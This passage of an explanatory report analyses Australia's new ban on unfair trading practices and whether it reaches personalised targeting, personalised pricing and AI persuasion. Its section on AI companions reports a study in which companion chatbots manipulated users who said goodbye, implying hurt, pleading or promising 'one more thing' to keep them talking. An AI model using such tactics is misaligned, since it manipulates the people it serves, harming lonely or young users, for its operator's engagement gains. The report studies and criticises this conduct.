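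The Bills Digest has a good reply on detriment. Courts already consider distress and embarrassment in unconscionable conduct cases such as *Lux*, which concerned vacuum cleaner sales to elderly people, and they can grant injunctions and other remedies without putting a price on the harm. A financial threshold would also excuse a design that wasted ten minutes of a million people's time. But the reply doesn't tell a business which sales techniques are manipulative, and that question became harder when "unreasonably" was removed from the bill's manipulation limb after the Australian Industry Group commented.

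The Law Council of Australia's competition and consumer committee took up this point in the Senate inquiry. It asked Parliament to add a word such as "significantly" or "materially", and warned that the ban might otherwise catch a wide range of common and benign conduct. It also wanted the memorandum to explain what "wrongful interference" and "generally accepted" marketing meant. The committee's argument was the stronger one. Paterson's own test had a materiality threshold, and a similar one for manipulation probably would not protect any design worth suing over. The committee also found a wrong cross-reference in subsection (3), which is presumably still there because Parliament made no amendments.

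The size of the penalties makes this uncertainty more serious. For breaches from 28 March 2026, the maximum for a company is the greatest of $100 million, three times the benefit it gained or, if the court can't determine that benefit, 30 per cent of its adjusted turnover during the breach period, according to the Bills Digest. The $100 million figure was previously $50 million. An individual faces up to $2.5 million.

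The Law Council's committee had earlier argued that breaches of a general ban should lead only to undertakings, injunctions and remedial orders, with fines reserved for more specific bans. Section 18 works this way, since a business that breaches only that section pays no civil penalty. The comparison is fair, but a company that expects nothing worse than an order to stop can profit from a bad design until the regulator catches it. Courts can also set penalties well below the maximum when a business has made an honest mistake about a new rule.

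### Objections from consumer groups

Consumer groups thought the exposure draft lacked its "most important element", a plain statement that businesses must not engage in unfair practices. The Consumer Policy Research Centre (CPRC) and its allies also complained that the draft focused on the sales process and neglected problems that arise later.

Subsection (1) of the bill contains a plain statement, but the definition in subsection (2) limits its effect. A practice is unfair "if, and only if" it meets the conditions in that definition, so a court can't ban something just because it seems unfair. A trader who charges a desperate customer a very high price, and explains it clearly, is probably still within the law. The bill better addresses the complaint about later problems, because the ban extends to conduct after the sale.

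By May 2026, CPRC and 19 other organisations wanted the Senate to pass the bill as soon as possible. They also asked for the grey list to include lead generation, which they defined as using obscure or misleading means to collect people's contact details for sales pitches. They described a person on income support, then experiencing family violence, who agreed to a home visit believing it was only a product demonstration. The salesperson pressed the customer into buying an expensive vacuum cleaner that evening and arranged the finance. Advocates later had the debt waived, but the customer is now homeless. The groups accepted that the general test would catch many such cases, so leaving lead generation off the list reduces the law's clarity more than its coverage.

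### Financial services and small businesses

The ban does not cover financial products and services. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission Act has separate consumer protection rules for those, and Parliament did not add a matching ban to it. The new law therefore would not apply to the book-up credit in *Kobelt*, even if a court thought that Kobelt had manipulated his customers.

CPRC and its allies asked for a matching provision. They pointed out that people often buy a car or solar panels in the same transaction as credit, insurance or a warranty, and that some investment apps use game-like designs to urge people to invest. The Australian Banking Association replied that its members already face extensive and overlapping regulation. The consumer groups answered that the existing duty to act efficiently, honestly and fairly gives customers no rights of their own when a firm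 breaches it. Their case is strongest for bundled sales, where the ban would cover the pressure to buy the solar panels but not the pressure to take the loan.

Small businesses have the new protections for standard form subscription contracts but not the general ban. In June 2026 the government used Treasury's *Unfair trading practices protections for small businesses* (2026) to consult on extending the ban to them. The proposal would protect a business with fewer than 100 employees or less than $10 million in annual turnover when it buys goods or services as a consumer would. The government also sought views on unfair conduct in other dealings between businesses, including franchises, and on financial services.

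One question in the paper was whether the extended ban should exempt conduct reasonably necessary to protect a supplier's legitimate interests, the test Paterson and her co-authors opposed for consumers. Other questions were whether the ban should apply only where the supplier has greater bargaining power, and whether it should cover only financial harm.

Libatique (2026) reported in *Insurers, small business split over unfair trading law expansion* that submissions closed on 10 July, with insurers and small business divided over the extension. The Treasury was then to prepare an impact statement for the government's final decision. Any change to the ACL also needs consultation and agreement with the states and territories. Thompson and colleagues wrote that the government hoped to introduce further legislation later in 2026.

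## Would the ban reach personalised targeting and AI persuasion?

The streaming service with six cancellation screens shows the same screens to everyone who tries to leave, so a regulator can check the design by trying to cancel. Personalised targeting uses data about a person to choose which advertisement, offer, price or message they see, and when, so it is harder to check. AI chatbots can extend this to conversation by adapting each message to the customer's last reply.

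### Paterson on targeting and AI

In *The Hidden Harms of Targeted Advertising by Algorithms* (2021), Paterson, Chang and colleagues argued that targeting can manipulate people's decisions and narrow the range of products they see. The narrowing is easy to overlook. If an algorithm has classed someone as a likely buyer of expensive phone plans, she may never see the cheap ones or know there is anything to complain about.

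Many countries have responded to targeted advertising with privacy law and data rights. Paterson and her five co-authors supported those measures but doubted that rights based on consent would be enough. For example, a customer might share her browsing history to get better recommendations without imagining that a shop could use it to work out when she feels worst. Paterson and her colleagues wanted consumer law to provide bans and warnings as well as general prohibitions on misleading and unconscionable or unfair conduct.

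In *Consumer protection law and AI*, Paterson and Maker (2024) took a similar view of AI as a whole. They argued that consumer law should do more where the risks are significant and consumers are vulnerable, and that consumer uses of AI meet both conditions. They thought the law was probably flexible enough to adapt to AI, but that it needed recalibrating. Both works came out before Parliament drafted section 28B, so applying them to the Act is an inference.

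### The Treasury's view and its critics

The Australian Treasury concluded in its *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) that the ACL's broad protections were "generally well adapted" to the risks of AI products. Most of those it consulted thought the existing rules on misleading and sharp practice were adequate. Some pointed out that section 18 works better against factual errors than against omissions or against subtle persuasion through targeted advertising.

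On omissions, the Treasury replied that the existing burden on consumers was appropriate. For example, it said, a shop whose chatbot recommends appliances from the shop's own range need not mention a rival's lower price unless it has let customers expect a comparison across all sellers. On advertising, the Treasury said the same rules apply whatever technology a business uses. It cited Trivago, a hotel comparison site that had to pay penalties in 2022 because its algorithm's results misled consumers.

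That deals with the worry that AI might escape the law altogether, but it doesn't help someone who buys something because a truthful advertisement reached her at a bad moment. When it discussed advertising, the Treasury also relied on the government's promise to ban unfair trading, so the review is weak evidence that the old law was enough.

The government nonetheless treated the finding as reassurance and promised only "a handful of minor changes" in Treasury Ministers' *Review confirms consumer law protects Australians in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025). In a University of Sydney submission on the exposure draft of the ban, Weatherall and Zeng (2026) recalled the Treasury's assurance and the government's National AI Plan, which describes existing law, including the ACL, as sufficient to protect Australians but promises to address any gaps. The exact reach of section 28B matters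 more as the government relies more on the ACL to deal with AI.

Kayleen Manwaring, the UNSW academic who had warned against very broad bans on commercial influence, saw a gap in the existing law. In October 2024 she told Adams, for SmartCompany's *Neural Notes* column, that a business is clearly liable if its chatbot gives customers false information. But she thought the law did not properly deal with a chatbot that says nothing misleading and uses "doom and gloom" to push vulnerable people into buying things they don't need. She added that AI makes it cheap to tailor campaigns to a person's mental health, disability or history of addiction.

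Section 28B probably closes most of this gap. Suppose a chatbot selling home alarms keeps describing real burglaries to a nervous pensioner until he buys one. The grey list includes putting a consumer under unreasonable pressure, and he has spent money on something he didn't need. But the ban would not apply if the chatbot were selling burglary insurance, because Parliament left out financial products.

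### An experiment with AI companions

AI companions are chatbots that play a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character. About 200,000 Australian children, or 8 per cent of those aged 10 to 17, have used one, according to figures from the national online safety regulator reported by UTS (2026).

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp studied what happens when a user says goodbye to an AI companion app in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). Many of these apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so their owners gain if people stay longer.

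The researchers first audited six popular apps. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say it was leaving. They collected 200 replies from each app, and two people coded them by hand. Across five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies counted as manipulative, with rates from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

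Their definition is broad. About a third of the manipulative replies, the largest category, suggested that the user was leaving too soon, which a friend might also say. In other, much stranger replies, some companions implied that leaving would hurt them, and some role-played holding the user back.

To test whether such replies work, the researchers recruited 1,178 American adults to chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a farewell, and the companion answered with a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, assigned at random. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. The researchers analysed the results for 1,161 participants after excluding those who failed a comprehension question.

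After the neutral goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The least effective reply, a plea that the companion existed only for the user, still kept them for 42 seconds. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger explained some of the extra messages across all five replies. Enjoyment explained none of the increase. In a sample of the conversations that continued, three-quarters of participants repeated that they wanted to leave.

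Random assignment makes this good evidence that the replies changed behaviour. But each participant had only one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, and the researchers told them when to say goodbye. Long-term users of a companion chatbot may react more strongly, or may have learned to ignore such replies. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app, so some companies may have a commercial reason to drop them.

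### Three cases under four rules

No court has applied section 28B, so the answers in this table are analysis. The last column is an inference from the test Paterson and her co-authors proposed in December 2024, and she might apply it differently. *Contentious AI* (Flack and Hughes, 2026), a law firm briefing published while the bill was before Parliament, listed personalised promotions among the open questions.

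| | Misleading conduct (section 18) | Unconscionable conduct (section 21) | Section 28B | Paterson's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement timed to inferred distress | Probably lawful | Unlawful only in an extreme case | Arguable breach | Probable breach if the timing changed the decision |
| Undisclosed personalised price | Breach only if customers reasonably expect a common price | Probably lawful | Arguable breach, because of the missing information | Arguable breach, for the same reason |
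| Companion app that discourages leaving | Probably lawful | Unlawful only in an extreme case | Probable breach | Probable breach if staying counts as economic behaviour |

Suppose a retailer's software infers from a woman's late-night browsing that her relationship has just ended. At one in the morning it shows her an accurate advertisement for a $900 "fresh start" coaching course, and she buys it. To win under section 18, she would have to show that she could reasonably expect the retailer to explain why it showed her the advertisement at that moment, and few people expect that. Section 21 might apply if the retailer had set out to find distressed people and sell them something useless, but selling a decent course at a moment of weakness is unlikely to be unconscionable.

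Under section 28B, the regulator would argue that the timing manipulated her into acting against her interests. DLA Piper seems to expect arguments like this, because it advises businesses to check whether they are misusing consumer data to "nudge" people. The retailer would reply that targeted advertising is generally accepted marketing, which the Explanatory Memorandum says the ban is not meant to catch. The regulator has the better argument, because using a breakup to time a sale takes advantage of her reduced ability to judge the offer, whereas advertising tents to someone who reads about camping appeals to that person's interests.

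Under Paterson's wording, the regulator wouldn't have to prove detriment, which might be hard under section 28B if the course was worth $900. It would only have to show that the timing materially distorted the decision. Paterson also accepts that grief can make someone vulnerable, and expects courts to consider a person's characteristics when a business addresses that person alone. An advertising system addresses millions of people one at a time, so a court would have to decide whether to treat them as individuals or as the public.

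A hotel site that personalises prices might charge one customer $240 for a room and another $200 because its data suggest that the first will pay more. Neither customer would know what the other paid. Businesses already set prices in similar ways. According to CHOICE's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2024), a joint submission from consumer groups, the dating service Tinder agreed to stop setting prices by age after European authorities investigated it. CHOICE had found similar pricing in Australia in 2020.

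The $240 price is accurate, so the site would breach section 18 only if it presented the price as standard, or if customers could reasonably expect everyone to pay the same. Charging an extra $40 is very unlikely to be unconscionable. Under section 28B, the loss is easy to prove, but the interference is not, because the customer saw the full price and chose to pay it. The regulator's best argument would be that the site left out material information, because the customer might have looked elsewhere if she had known that others were paying $200.

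If the site discloses that its prices are personalised, that argument mostly disappears, though the customer still pays $40 more. Paterson's wording is limited in the same way, because a high price does not in itself distort a decision. Parliament could have dealt with pricing separately. The Bills Digest records that the Consumer Policy Research Centre asked for obligations on personalised and dynamic pricing, or at least a timetable for considering them. Senator Fatima Payman had campaigned for a ban on raising prices according to a customer's browsing history or device. Gilbert + Tobin's *Dark patterns to face the light of day* (2026) notes that the exposure draft contained no specific ban on dynamic pricing. The Act's separate pricing rules cover only transaction charges.

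In the third case, a paying subscriber to a companion app says goodnight, the chatbot replies that it has one more thing to tell him, and he stays. Section 18 is a poor fit because, although a chatbot's "I need you" is probably false, most adults know they are talking to software. A child might not know this. Section 21 might apply to a company that deliberately preyed on lonely people, but it is unlikely to apply to an ordinary attempt to keep a user chatting.

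Section 28B fits this case better than either older rule. It covers conduct after a sale, and the memorandum counts wasted time as detriment. The section refers only to "a decision", without specifying an economic one, and the memorandum's account of manipulation includes any change in behaviour against the consumer's interests, although the app's owner might argue that ending a chat is not covered because the memorandum mentions economic decisions when it explains distortion. The new subscription rules would not help the user, because he is ending a chat, not cancelling a contract.

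Paterson's wording is less certain to apply here, because it does refer to economic decisions or behaviour. European law may offer an answer. In *Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice*, Esposito and Ferreira (2024) argue that designs which keep people online longer can breach the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), because the European Court of Justice reads "transactional decision" broadly to include decisions directly related to a purchase. Paterson wanted Australian judges to consult European cases, and this reading would bring the companion app within her test. In November 2026, Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which is separate from consumer law and requires large technology companies to reduce the risk of online harm before it occurs (Associated Press, *Australia passes online safety law*, 2026).

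### Problems of proof

A regulator could use screenshots of Audible's cancellation path as evidence in court. A screenshot of a targeted advertisement shows only what one customer saw, so the regulator would also need the company's records of who else saw it and why. Test accounts can sometimes supply the missing evidence, as they did in the companion audit, where the researchers could say goodbye as often as they liked. They are less useful for the coaching course, because an investigator would have to give each account a convincing breakup history.

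Even with the records, it may be hard to explain why a system acted as it did. The Treasury accepted that customers may struggle to get technical evidence about an AI system, partly because companies regard that evidence as valuable intellectual property. But it decided against copying a directive the European Commission had proposed in 2022, under which courts would sometimes presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's failure. The Treasury found too little evidence that Australia needed this and saw no need for AI-specific changes to the ACCC's powers.

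The *Trivago* case supports the Treasury's position where the regulator is concerned, because the ACCC proved that an algorithm's results misled people. A customer who has lost $40 on a hotel room is in a much worse position to prove this. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, recommends easing the burden of proof for people harmed by AI. Without a similar change in Australia, enforcement against targeted practices will depend heavily on the ACCC.

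Section 28B makes one part of the proof easier, because a likely effect is enough. The regulator could use experiments like the one on companions to show how people tend to react. But a court may want evidence about the actual service. The best source would often be the company's own tests of its designs, which is why the fall in Epic's undo rate was useful evidence.

A company may also not have intended the result. Software that learns from sales figures could detect that certain people buy more at one in the morning without anyone at the company knowing that those people are distressed. The companion audit can't show whether a company wrote the manipulative replies or the language model produced them unprompted. Intent doesn't matter under section 18, and according to the memorandum, manipulation under section 28B does not require dishonesty. Unconscionability is harder to prove if nobody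 at the company knew what was happening. The ACL can attribute the knowledge of directors, employees and agents to a company. The Treasury thought this worked well enough for now, but said that more autonomous AI might require another look.

Paterson's wording has an advantage here that she did not rely on in 2024. In ordinary English, "manipulate" suggests a purpose, so a company could argue that it can't manipulate people by accident. It is much easier to say that a system distorted a choice without anyone intending it to. Regulators can also argue this under the Act's distortion limb, but there they must also prove that the distortion was unreasonable.

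The harm to each person may be very small. The most effective reply in the companion experiment kept people 82 seconds longer than the neutral goodbye. Every night, that would add up to about eight hours a year, although a single conversation can't show that the effect would last. The Act doesn't require "material" detriment, so a court could count even the 82 seconds. Neither the Act nor Paterson's wording has a way to add up small harms from different companies, which was part of her reason for dropping the detriment requirement.

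Specific rules would avoid some of these problems. If the law required businesses to disclose personalised prices, or banned them from using inferred distress to time advertisements, the regulator would not have to prove what each customer would otherwise have done. The subscription rules already work this way. But businesses can redesign their practices to avoid narrow rules, as Paterson and Brody pointed out in 2014, so Australia would still need a general ban.
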